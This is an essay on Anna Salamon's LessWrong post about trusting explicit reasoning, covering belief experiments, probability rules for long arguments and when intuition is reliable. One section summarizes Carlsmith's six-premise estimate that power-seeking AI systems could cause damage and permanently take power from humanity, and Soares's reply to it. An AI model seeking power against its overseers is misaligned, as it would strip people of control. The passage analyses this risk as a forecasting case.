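# Anna Salamon's "Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy" and when to act on explicit arguments

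## What the post argues

Anna Salamon published *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* on 29 October 2010 on LessWrong, a group blog about how to think and decide better. She then worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In the essay, she asks why sensible people so often back away from thinking a matter through, whether they are right to, and what they could learn that would make their conclusions safer to act on. She argues that people should find out where each way of judging has worked before and rely on it there.

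Explicit reasoning is reasoning whose steps and assumptions a person can state in words and check one by one. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, but a household budget and an argument that one ought to give away half of one's income also qualify. Most of what people do rests instead on habit, imitation, or feelings, such as a sense that a certain street is not safe. LessWrong writers also distinguished near mode (concrete, felt expectation about what will happen) from far mode (abstract belief about distant or general matters). Somebody who professes an afterlife and still dreads death has a far-mode belief that conflicts with a near-mode expectation. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. For example, a traveler who works out from a timetable that the bus will come at ten past has reasoned explicitly and ended with a near-mode expectation.

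### The fear of reasoning into error

Salamon starts with people who stop thinking about something because they fear they will end up with false beliefs. This is different from the more familiar habit of avoiding a question because the answer might hurt, such as whether a failure was one's own fault. A believer will not question the faith for fear that doubt will lead to damnation, and someone with a rule against walking alone at night will not examine the rule for fear that a good-sounding argument will lead them into danger. Salamon admits to hesitating in the same way over several topics that she fears will leave her disoriented. They are Pascal's wager (the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward should govern how one lives), infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes in a universe with infinitely many people), the simulation argument (that we may well be living inside a computer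 simulation) and the worry that she is a Boltzmann brain (a momentary mind formed by chance, with memories of a past that never happened).

Salamon calls the policy "Ostrich Theory," the view that a person will act more sensibly by not thinking any further. Some people follow it without putting it into words, and others defend it openly. She counts among its full or partial defenders religious writers who warn Christians against clever arguments, and people who urge others to take the outside view, which means estimating from similar past cases or other people's judgment instead of from one's own model of the case. In a footnote, she sets aside two further fears. One is of what the neighbors will think. The other is that some part of oneself will use a new belief as an excuse, which is why a former smoker might decline to read a study on the benefits of nicotine.

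A year earlier, Phil Goetz had explained on LessWrong how the absurd-sounding Ostrich Theory could be true, in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). ("Memetic" comes from "meme", an idea that spreads from person to person somewhat as a germ does.) Goetz begins with the writer A. J. Jacobs, who spent a year trying to obey every commandment in the Bible and found many of them impossible, illegal or embarrassing. This troubles very few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God. Goetz argues that a community that has lived with a religion for centuries develops an unspoken agreement about which parts its members may ignore, and that new converts lack this agreement. He grew up on missionaries' stories of converts who, on first reading the Bible, refused to let women missionaries teach them, or prayed and assumed that God would do as they asked.

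Goetz likens the unspoken agreement to antibodies and stresses that these antibodies are illogical blind spots. A person who has learned to value consistency will notice and remove some of them, and an idea that had lain dormant for years can then direct action. On this account, a little reason may leave someone worse off than none. Goetz ends the essay by advising people to pay attention when their own conclusions seem repulsive and to know that the disorder can affect anyone, but does not conclude that they should stop thinking.

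The evidence is mostly anecdote. Goetz's one statistic comes from a 2005 study of 75 Muslim terrorists, of whom over half had gone to a Western college and only 9% to a madrassa, or religious school. Goetz infers that Western habits of seeking logical closure had turned an inherited creed into a program of action. But people who plan attacks abroad also need languages, money and visas, which college-educated people are more likely to have. A commenter on the essay raised a similar doubt about the converts: changing religion as an adult is a radical step, so people who do it are likely to be zealous already. In one of Goetz's own examples, Americans professed for generations that all people are equal, while blind spots kept them from freeing slaves or letting women vote. Goetz rightly presents this as cultural immunity, but here the immunity did harm, and the people who took the stated belief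 literally were right.

### From harmless beliefs to harmful acts

Salamon grants that the disorder is real and builds an argument on it. She begins by observing that most people would behave bizarrely if they acted on their stated beliefs. A Christian might give away every possession, and rejoice at the death of a child who seemed sure of heaven. Somebody "99% confident" about an election might bet their life savings on the result. Few people do such things, because what they say they believe has little effect on what they do. They act from habit, feeling and imitation and make up the reasons afterwards, so their bad abstract reasoning does them little harm.

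Problems arise when people base their actions on theory. Salamon's examples include most early Communists, many who have gone to war for religion or nation, people who go to great lengths to keep kosher, and friends of hers so strict about literal honesty that they turned down jobs requiring a loyalty oath and would not click "agree" on a video game's terms. Another is Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who wrote a treatise on how technology affects people and murdered several people. He is the most important example for her argument because, in her view, his beliefs were only ordinarily crazy, but he was unusually ready to act on them.

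People struggle to live by reason because their abstract reasoning is bad and they are afraid of it. These two barriers reinforce each other. Someone who never relies on arguments gets no practice in telling good ones from bad, and when a first attempt goes badly, the fear looks justified.

Salamon says that she took many of these points from Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, and asks readers to give him the credit and her the blame. According to a commenter on Goetz's essay, Vassar had a related theory that nerds are people who follow the spoken rules of adult life because they never picked up the unspoken rules that differ from them.

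The argument's first step has a gap, because people who do not act on a belief may not hold it. One reader of the post pointed out that the economist Steven Landsburg drew that conclusion from the same facts about Christians. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in many different ways, and that a person may have only some of these dispositions. In such cases it is wrong to say simply that the person believes or does not believe. If that is correct, ordinary people who profess strange or dangerous beliefs without acting on them do not fully hold those beliefs, and Kaczynski differed from them in belief as well as in conduct. Salamon's practical problem remains either way, because someone who sincerely asserts something and ignores it still has to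 decide whether to start acting on it.

### Whether the examples show too much reasoning

In the comments under *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, cousin_it raised a more damaging objection, finding the essay weird because Salamon seemed to be avoiding the obvious lesson of her own examples. On this reading, the kosher household and the religious warrior are both cases of "putting ideals over personal gain, not reasoning over instinct". They act too much on their stated values, and their stated beliefs about the world have little to do with it. cousin_it thought that reasoning for one's own benefit is much safer and hardly needs special precautions, since people drop a crazy scheme as soon as it stops benefiting them.

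Vassar disagreed, saying that people do die in religious wars because their reasoning is abnormally explicit. Another commenter, byrnema, described how that might happen. A group finds a principle that works well in one setting and comes to regard it as universal. When the principle leads to something monstrous in another setting, the members feel a twinge of conscience but overrule it because the deduction is valid. Others doubted that deduction has much to do with it. One, multifoliaterose, pointed to ordinary base motives such as the pleasure of feeling superior and the fear of rejection, while NancyLebovitz thought that religious wars mostly stand in for conflicts over territory, ethnicity and money. Multifoliaterose also drew a useful distinction between the people who originate a doctrine, who probably reason explicitly more than most, and those who join later, who need not.

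By that distinction, only some of Salamon's examples fit well. The friends who refuse to click "agree" do, because they took a rule that everyone endorses and derived from it something that almost nobody does. Kaczynski and the founding Communists also fit. The typical soldier in a religious war fits badly, and the kosher household perhaps worst of all, because dietary law is the sort of inherited custom that Salamon elsewhere contrasts with theorizing. Even the examples that fit are all failures. Salamon does not include people whose explicit reasoning led them to do something odd and right, and without them nobody can say how dangerous acting on theory is in general.

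David Gerard's story in the same thread is a counterexample to cousin_it's claim that self-interest keeps reasoning safe. Gerard joined a multi-level marketing company, a business whose members earn by recruiting more members, and lost a year and most friendships to it. The reasoning for joining was "all very logical", while the warnings from family and friends were only rules of thumb. Gerard left after months of doubt, not as soon as the scheme stopped paying. This is only one story, but it shows a person reasoning step by step into a personal loss, which cousin_it said the examples lacked.

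One reader objected to Salamon's account of the fear of reasoning, saying it unfairly classes the outside view as a refusal to think. People who recommend the outside view are making a claim about how much to trust one's own thoughts compared with other sources. The objection is correct, and Salamon could accept it with little change to her argument, because she already recommends checking how well each way of judging has worked in the past, which is an outside view of one's own mind.

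The other objection is that Salamon considers only the danger of false conclusions, although some true ones do more harm than good. The reader who raised it gave the example of someone who idealizes a parent or spouse, investigates, learns the truth and is left with a worse marriage. Another example was a member of a devout community who works out that its observances rest on superstition, and must then either pretend to believe or face the social consequences. Vassar replied that in practice true beliefs are always better to have than false ones, though acquiring them is not always worthwhile. He asserts this from experience, and the example of the devout doubter counts against it. Salamon offers a way to avoid error, so a person who is better off in error needs some other reason to adopt it.

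### The friend who is often wrong

As a remedy, Salamon proposes that people treat their own abstract reasoning like a friend who is often mistaken. The friend's advice may hurt you if you don't know this about him. Once you do, and know which subjects he gets wrong, you can hear him out and discount what he says instead of silencing him. Likewise, if you know the limits of a way of thinking, you lose nothing by learning what it implies.

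People also use reasoning to find those limits, and Salamon calls it the "meta-tool" in this role. They can check how often explicit argument, expert opinion and near-mode hunches have each been right on a given kind of question. Most of the essay's second half describes five habits for putting this idea into practice.

Using explicit reasoning to judge its own reliability is less circular than it may look, because checking whether past predictions came true is far easier than making them. But the method needs past cases, and Salamon's opening examples have almost none. Nobody has a record of being right or wrong about Boltzmann brains. For questions like that, a person can at best consult the record of a broader class, such as surprising philosophical arguments in general, and choosing the right class takes more explicit reasoning. One reader who loved the post still thought Salamon went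 too far in promising that "we can walk into rationality without fear".

Salamon herself raises a harder objection in her third footnote. She concedes that, according to studies Eliezer Yudkowsky had described, people cannot discount a source they know to be unreliable. She replies only that keeping explicit account of when the friend is right "should at least help". The footnote almost certainly refers to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert.

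Gilbert tested two old accounts of belief against each other. In Descartes's account, a person first understands a statement, then weighs it, and then accepts or rejects it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. If Descartes was right, distracting people should make them worse at identifying both true and false statements. Spinoza's account predicts that distraction interferes only with rejection, so people should remember false statements as true but not true statements as false.

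In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people unfamiliar statements labeled true or false and interrupted them on some trials. According to Yudkowsky, interruption reduced how often people correctly identified false statements from 55% to 35%, but made no real difference for true statements (55% without interruption, 58% with it).

The follow-up is closer to the case of Salamon's friend, because what people believed could affect a decision. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had people read crime reports aloud as the text crawled across a screen, with false statements marked by color. In some reports the false statements made the crime look worse, and in others they excused it. To distract them, some readers also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. Everyone then recommended a prison term of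 0 to 20 years.

| Average recommended sentence | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |
| Undistracted readers | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |

The distracted readers nearly doubled a prison sentence because of statements marked as false. The bottom row matters just as much for Salamon's purposes, because readers who could give the reports their full attention discounted most of what they had been told to discount. "Studies show we can't" is therefore too strong a summary of this experiment, which supports the narrower claim that people discount false statements badly when distracted.

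Later work has also challenged Gilbert's explanation. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), Vorms, Harris and Hahn repeated the 1990 experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. A fuller paper followed in 2022. Participants had to hold five random digits in memory while taking in each label. With plausible statements, they made Gilbert's error, mistaking false statements for true more often than true ones for false. With implausible statements, the error ran in the opposite direction, though less strongly. Spinoza's picture gives no reason to expect this reversal. A simpler account is that people who have forgotten a label fall back on how likely the statement sounds.

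Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, tested that account on 328 people, this time without distraction. One statement they used was the true but unlikely claim that in France one can marry a dead person. Their first planned test of the interaction between plausibility and label was not statistically significant, though they report replicating the effect in the study as a whole. They then used a statistical model to separate memory for the statement, memory for its label, and guessing. People's guesses about the label followed plausibility, as the simpler account requires. People also remembered the label better when it was surprising.

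The dispute continues. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, report brain-imaging results in Spinoza's favor, and Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic?*, read the earlier literature as showing that people tend to believe what they hear even when it is clearly flagged as false. On the other side, research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) finds that people consistently rate the same claim as truer when it comes from an expert or another credible source.

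Salamon's modest reply that keeping track should help seems about right for an attentive listener who knows the friend's habits. The case she has in mind is harder, because the unreliable friend is the reader's own reasoning. According to the plausibility results, the danger comes from false statements that sound likely, and people's own conclusions nearly always sound likely to them when they have just reached them.

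## Two habits for checking an argument: plan for error and beware rapid changes of belief

Someone who knows that a friend is often wrong still has to decide how much to discount his advice. Two of the five habits in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* bear on that decision. The first is to plan for errors in one's best guesses, and the second is to distrust beliefs that change quickly. Salamon gives each a few lines of practical advice and mostly leaves out the probability theory behind it.

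### Long chains and flawed arguments

Salamon thinks that theories people are "almost certain" of turn out wrong fairly often, because people are overconfident, look mainly for evidence that they are right, and overestimate conjunctions (claims that several things are all true). An argument with many steps is a conjunction, because it succeeds only if every step is right. If each of ten steps is 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Somebody who checks the steps one at a time and finds each convincing can easily miss this. If the steps all depend on one shared assumption, however, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and the chance can be as high as 90%.

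A failed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. They were concerned with scientific reports that put tiny probabilities on disasters. Such a report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, while the reader wants to know the probability of disaster. For any event X, with the bar read as "given that":

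P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

Suppose an argument makes X 99% likely, a reader is 80% confident that the argument is sound, and the reader would give X a 10% chance if it were unsound. The overall probability of X is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or about 81%. The chance that X is false has risen from 1% to 19%, which matters a great deal to someone about to bet their savings on X. The 10% is the hardest number to estimate because it has to come from outside the argument.

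Very small probabilities can change even more. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

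One of their real examples is the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had estimated the risk that it would produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it was meant to measure. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so the conclusion still looked right even though the argument for it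 was unsound.

Salamon first advises making predictions from as many angles as possible, using several theories, datasets, experts and disciplines. This helps to the extent that the angles fail independently. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, there is only a 4% chance that both are flawed. If both rely on the same dataset, the chance could be close to 20%. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used two independent arguments. The first was that any tiny black holes the machine made would decay almost at once. The second, in case the first was wrong, was that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

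She also tells readers to search for evidence against their view as hard as they would if a life depended on someone else's theory. Remembering past mistakes can motivate them to do this. The search may still miss something, so plans should include safeguards, alternatives and resources that would be useful for another purpose. For example, a person who leaves a job to start a company can keep some savings and learn skills that other employers want.

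When lines of argument conflict, Salamon recommends looking for more information rather than giving up or taking a vote. The conflict shows that at least one argument contains a mistake, and counting the arguments will not find it. But people often have to act before they find the mistake, and then they need some way to weigh the arguments, such as the formula above, which is a weighted average. Her advice works best as a rule about what to investigate next, and a person can follow it while using a weighted estimate in the meantime.

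### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an argument into steps can also make its conclusion look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Salamon worked, called this the multiple-stage fallacy in a post that Jeff Kaufman quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In Yudkowsky's example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance in August 2015 of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he then had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

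*Multiple stage fallacy* lists three mistakes behind such forecasts:

- People forget that each probability must assume that all the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has won four rounds is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and it is hard to take this fully into account while the wins are only imaginary.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates that the contested convention in Silver's sixth stage never took place.
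- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push the total as low as they like.

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI became the best-known test of this objection. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

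1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
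5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying his probabilities gave about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put quick numbers on the same six premises (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%) and got about 69%. A three-premise version gave him 77%. Soares took the gap between his own two answers as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. The difference between 5% and 69% comes from a smaller difference per premise, an average of about 61% for Carlsmith and 94% for Soares.

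Much of the disagreement was about AI itself, including how soon such systems would arrive and how well governments would respond to early accidents. Soares also objected to the method. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which gives about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares suggested breaking down the case for survival in the same way. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the danger seriously. Someone who gave these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that survival was only 22.5% likely.

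Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctions. For example, one should multiply probabilities to estimate how likely a person is to win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill is in finding the steps an argument needs. If a common cause links those steps, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, it should become a separate premise. Carlsmith also answered the survival argument by saying that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, for instance if the technical problem were easy enough for researchers who were not very competent.

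Carlsmith's argument about method is stronger, though this does not make his number right. The fallacy would produce a result of 5%, but so would good reasons to doubt several of the premises. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must lie in the numbers or in the choice of steps. Yudkowsky advises never reasoning this way, but the breakdown was useful because it let Carlsmith see that he gave substantial weight to "no" on many premises where Soares was above 90%. Soares's suggestion of splitting up both sides is a good check. Anyone who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%.

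*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. Ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance, make it about 65% likely. A person who lists enough routes and is unwilling to put any of them near zero can therefore make almost anything look probable.

Carlsmith no longer holds the 2021 estimate. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That figure has no 2070 deadline, so the two estimates are not quite comparable. Speaking for himself, not Anthropic, he argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that people should try to gain the ability to slow AI development when safety requires it.

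### Beliefs that move too fast

Salamon's third habit is for people whose opinions swing back and forth depending on what they last read or who they last talked to. A commenter on her post described people who enthusiastically take up one intellectual fad after another, while their friends correctly predict that they will drift back to their usual views. If their friends can predict this, they probably can too.

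Such people break the rule of conservation of expected evidence, which says that one's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. So if a discovery would raise someone's probability for a claim, failing to make that discovery must lower it at least slightly. Suppose someone gives a claim 30% and sees a one-in-four chance of finding evidence that would raise this to 60%. Without that evidence, their probability should fall to 20%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If they expected to stay at 30% instead, the average would be 37.5%, and their present 30% would be too low.

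Salamon overstates the rule when she writes that people should never be able to predict which way their probabilities will move. In the example, the person can be 75% sure that the probability will fall. The rule applies to the average change, which is zero here because a likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise.

It does rule out regular swings. A reader commenting on a later essay by Carlsmith considered someone who expects to go from 20% to 30% and back again ten times. A person at 20% can be at most two-thirds sure of ever reaching 30%, because otherwise their average future estimate would exceed 20% even if it fell to zero in every other case. By similar reasoning, a person at 30% can be at most seven-eighths sure of falling to 20%. The chance of ten full swings is therefore below half a percent. Anyone who confidently expects them is probably giving too much weight to whichever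 argument they are considering at the time.

Salamon suggests asking what emotion is behind rapid changes of belief. People who change their minds because they cannot bear to disagree with whoever they are talking to should get used to disagreement. People who seize on one theory after another because they hate not knowing need more tolerance for uncertainty.

### Books that would persuade anyone

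Salamon applies the rule to reading. If a person knows that supporters of some doctrine X have written books, and reading those books would predictably move the person toward X, then the person should move toward X without waiting to read them. A commenter, Alexflint, objected that this reasoning would apply to nearly any X, because enough reading, in the company of people who all believed the same thing, would change his mind whether or not the doctrine was true.

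David Gerard offered himself as a counterexample. He had studied Scientology in detail since 1995 and had never come any closer to joining. Someone replied that he had learned about it among its opponents, and Gerard conceded the point. Another reader noted that most disputed questions have books on several sides, and that nobody can know what they would conclude from reading them all without comparing the arguments.

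The dispute comes from failing to distinguish between expecting a book to contain good evidence and expecting it to be persuasive regardless of the evidence. Suppose a reader gives X a 20% chance and expects a book to leave them feeling 70% sure. If the book would have this effect whether X was true or false, feeling convinced afterwards is no evidence for X, and the reader should stay at 20%.

Now suppose the book would convince the reader 80% of the time if X were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Feeling convinced should then raise the reader's probability for X from 20% to about 33%, well short of 70%, and remaining unconvinced should lower it to about 8%. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, is 20%, so the reader has no reason to change their estimate before reading the book.

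Salamon's advice is right for people who already know roughly what evidence the books contain but haven't taken it into account. People who expect to be persuaded by a book's skill rather than its evidence should keep their current beliefs and take precautions, such as also reading the best opposing book. To tell which group they are in, they can ask whether an equally skillful book for the other side would have changed their beliefs just as much. One reader concluded from the exchange that if a single book could convert you to a view, you should hesitate to call the people who hold it crazy.

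### Expecting to be more afraid later

Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), applied the same rule to people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out, even though they had expected better models. He imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it was not. Their estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the same person might say 10% if asked while the danger still feels remote, then jump to 50% after seeing the model.

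Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070 at 65% and the total risk at 5%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if the systems did exist. He expected that actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him far more than an 8% risk would warrant.

The rule also limits how likely a small probability is to grow. The chance that it will ever double is at most one in two, and the chance that it will ever rise tenfold is at most one in ten. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. Carlsmith's extreme case is 0.00002%, a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad. Someone who holds that estimate can allow at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The same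 limits apply to people who are nearly certain of disaster, so someone at 99.99% should see almost no chance of ever becoming noticeably more hopeful.

Some people can reasonably expect to worry more later. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is going down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile on, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. There is therefore an 80% chance that the passengers will see no sign and their risk will rise to 10%. They can expect that rise, but nothing in the example would justify a jump to 50%.

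This assumes that the later judgment is the better one. A person with a flying phobia knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith says that which self to trust is a judgment call. On AI, he tends to trust his later self, who will have more information, and he says he would defer just as readily if that self turned out to be less afraid.

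He also warns against clinging to an old number for the sake of consistency. By the rule, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate had at most a 50% chance of ever doubling, and it more than doubled soon afterwards. He considers whether new evidence could justify the change, but is also willing to say the first figure was wrong.

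## When intuition, custom and motive should check an argument

A nervous flyer can overrule the fear by looking up how few planes crash. Most conflicts between an argument and a feeling are harder to settle, because nobody has counted the cases. *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* includes three habits for these conflicts. Salamon tells readers to compare their arguments with what people customarily do, what they themselves actually expect to happen, and what they actually want. She does not assume that either side is usually right.

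### Custom, expectation and desire

The first habit Salamon lists is recognizing implicit knowledge, the know-how that people hold in habits and customs but can't explain. For example, someone might say that boiling red kidney beans drives out evil spirits. The explanation is wrong, but undercooked kidney beans are poisonous, so a person who rejected the custom along with the explanation could get sick. She warns against this mistake and against assuming that tradition beats one's own models. She advises watching how different groups act and what results they get.

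One commenter went much further and argued that most people in a Western society end up about equally happy whatever they do, so it is simplest to pick some colleagues or classmates whose lives seem to be going tolerably well and copy their beliefs and actions. Another reader replied that copying works only while enough other people are trying to find the right answer. Similarly, buying a bit of every company on the stock market works only because other investors study the companies. This objection is stronger against everyone copying than against one person doing it. But even one person has to choose whom to copy, and would do badly by copying colleagues who all sell for the same pyramid scheme.

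Salamon's fourth habit is to keep track of both near-mode expectations and far-mode beliefs, whichever one decides to act on. Her examples show that either can be wrong. A person may know that there are no ghosts and still be afraid of them in an old house, while a visitor to Stalin's Russia may argue for Communism and still have a sinking feeling during the tour. The habit helps people avoid acting on one judgment while ignoring information reflected in the other. Salamon suggests working out what the gut feeling predicts and why, and then picturing the opposing evidence concretely, since abstract statements are unlikely to change the feeling. A commenter recommended building things out of one's abstract ideas to turn "head-knowledge" into "fingers-knowledge".

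The fifth habit is to let one's actual wants, emotions and behavior set at least part of one's priorities. Salamon thinks people very often go wrong by adopting a goal that isn't theirs. They say they care most about their own well-being, or abolishing suffering, or the average happiness of everyone alive. Then they either can't find the motivation to pursue it or get drawn into a series of actions they dread. Ordinary wants can prevent this. For example, a person who has become thoroughly confused about whether morality has any basis will still want to pull a baby off the train tracks.

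One reader thought the fifth habit repeated the first, because people's ideas of their own goals are theories that can be mistaken like any others. But wants can also corrupt reasoning. Salamon admits that she often wants to win arguments when she would rather be curious, and a person who always acted on that want would reason worse. So she lets such wants set only some of a person's priorities.

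### When intuition deserves trust

Salamon says to trust arguments and gut expectations in different situations "according to their strengths", and to learn those strengths from track records. She does not say what to do without a track record. The best-known answer is in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had spent his studying experienced professionals who decide well under pressure. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only if the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

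Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They could do this because they had more than ten years of experience with fires. Stock traders get plenty of practice, but any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. In Philip Tetlock's study of long-range political forecasting, which ran for about fifteen years, highly educated experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

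Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

The strength of a hunch is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Skill in one task also may not carry over to a similar one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but unable to judge whether its shares are cheap.

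The two conditions work quite well on Salamon's examples. Most adults have had years of practice at noticing when others are tense or afraid, whereas the visitor's belief that Communism would turn out well was a long-range political forecast. The visitor's sinking feeling therefore deserved more trust than the theory, at least about how people were living at the time, although a well-staged tour might have prevented the feeling. Fear of ghosts doesn't meet the conditions, because nobody has learned it from practice with ghosts.

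Even when a hunch fails the test, the argument against it may still be wrong. The experts in Tetlock's study presumably had theories as well as hunches, and their forecasts were still poor.

Later writers have kept both conditions. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (2023) applies them to staff who work with athletes. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of Kahneman, also believes that good intuitions are specific to a subject and require long training with feedback.

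### Formulas are not arguments

A large body of research seems at first to favor explicit reasoning over intuition. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts, mostly in medicine and psychology, with a formula or other fixed rule. Topics included throat infections, college grades, suicide attempts and job turnover. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in 63 studies and about as well as the experts in 65, and the experts did clearly better in only 8.

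But a formula of this kind is very different from a verbal argument. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every fact in his favor. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess did not have to explain why any of the facts mattered, because he could compare the scores with what the men went on to do. Someone who argues from first principles that a revolution will end poverty has no comparable results to check the argument against.

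Formulas are also more consistent than people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then worked out a formula to predict each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer to the same data. Persuasive arguments don't have this advantage, since people can be just as inconsistent in what they find persuasive.

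The computer scientist Benjamin Recht explains why formulas do so well. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee the result. Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record will reoffend, and a forecaster has to give all of them the same probability, p. A common way to score the forecast is to square its distance from what happened, counting 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. The average score, where lower is better, is:

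0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

The average score is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3, the group's actual rate. A forecaster who said 50% would get 0.25. So once everyone agrees to use the same data and judge forecasts by their average score, the best possible forecast is a statistic. This assumes that the future will resemble the past and covers only questions with a short list of possible answers. Formulas also go out of date as the population changes.

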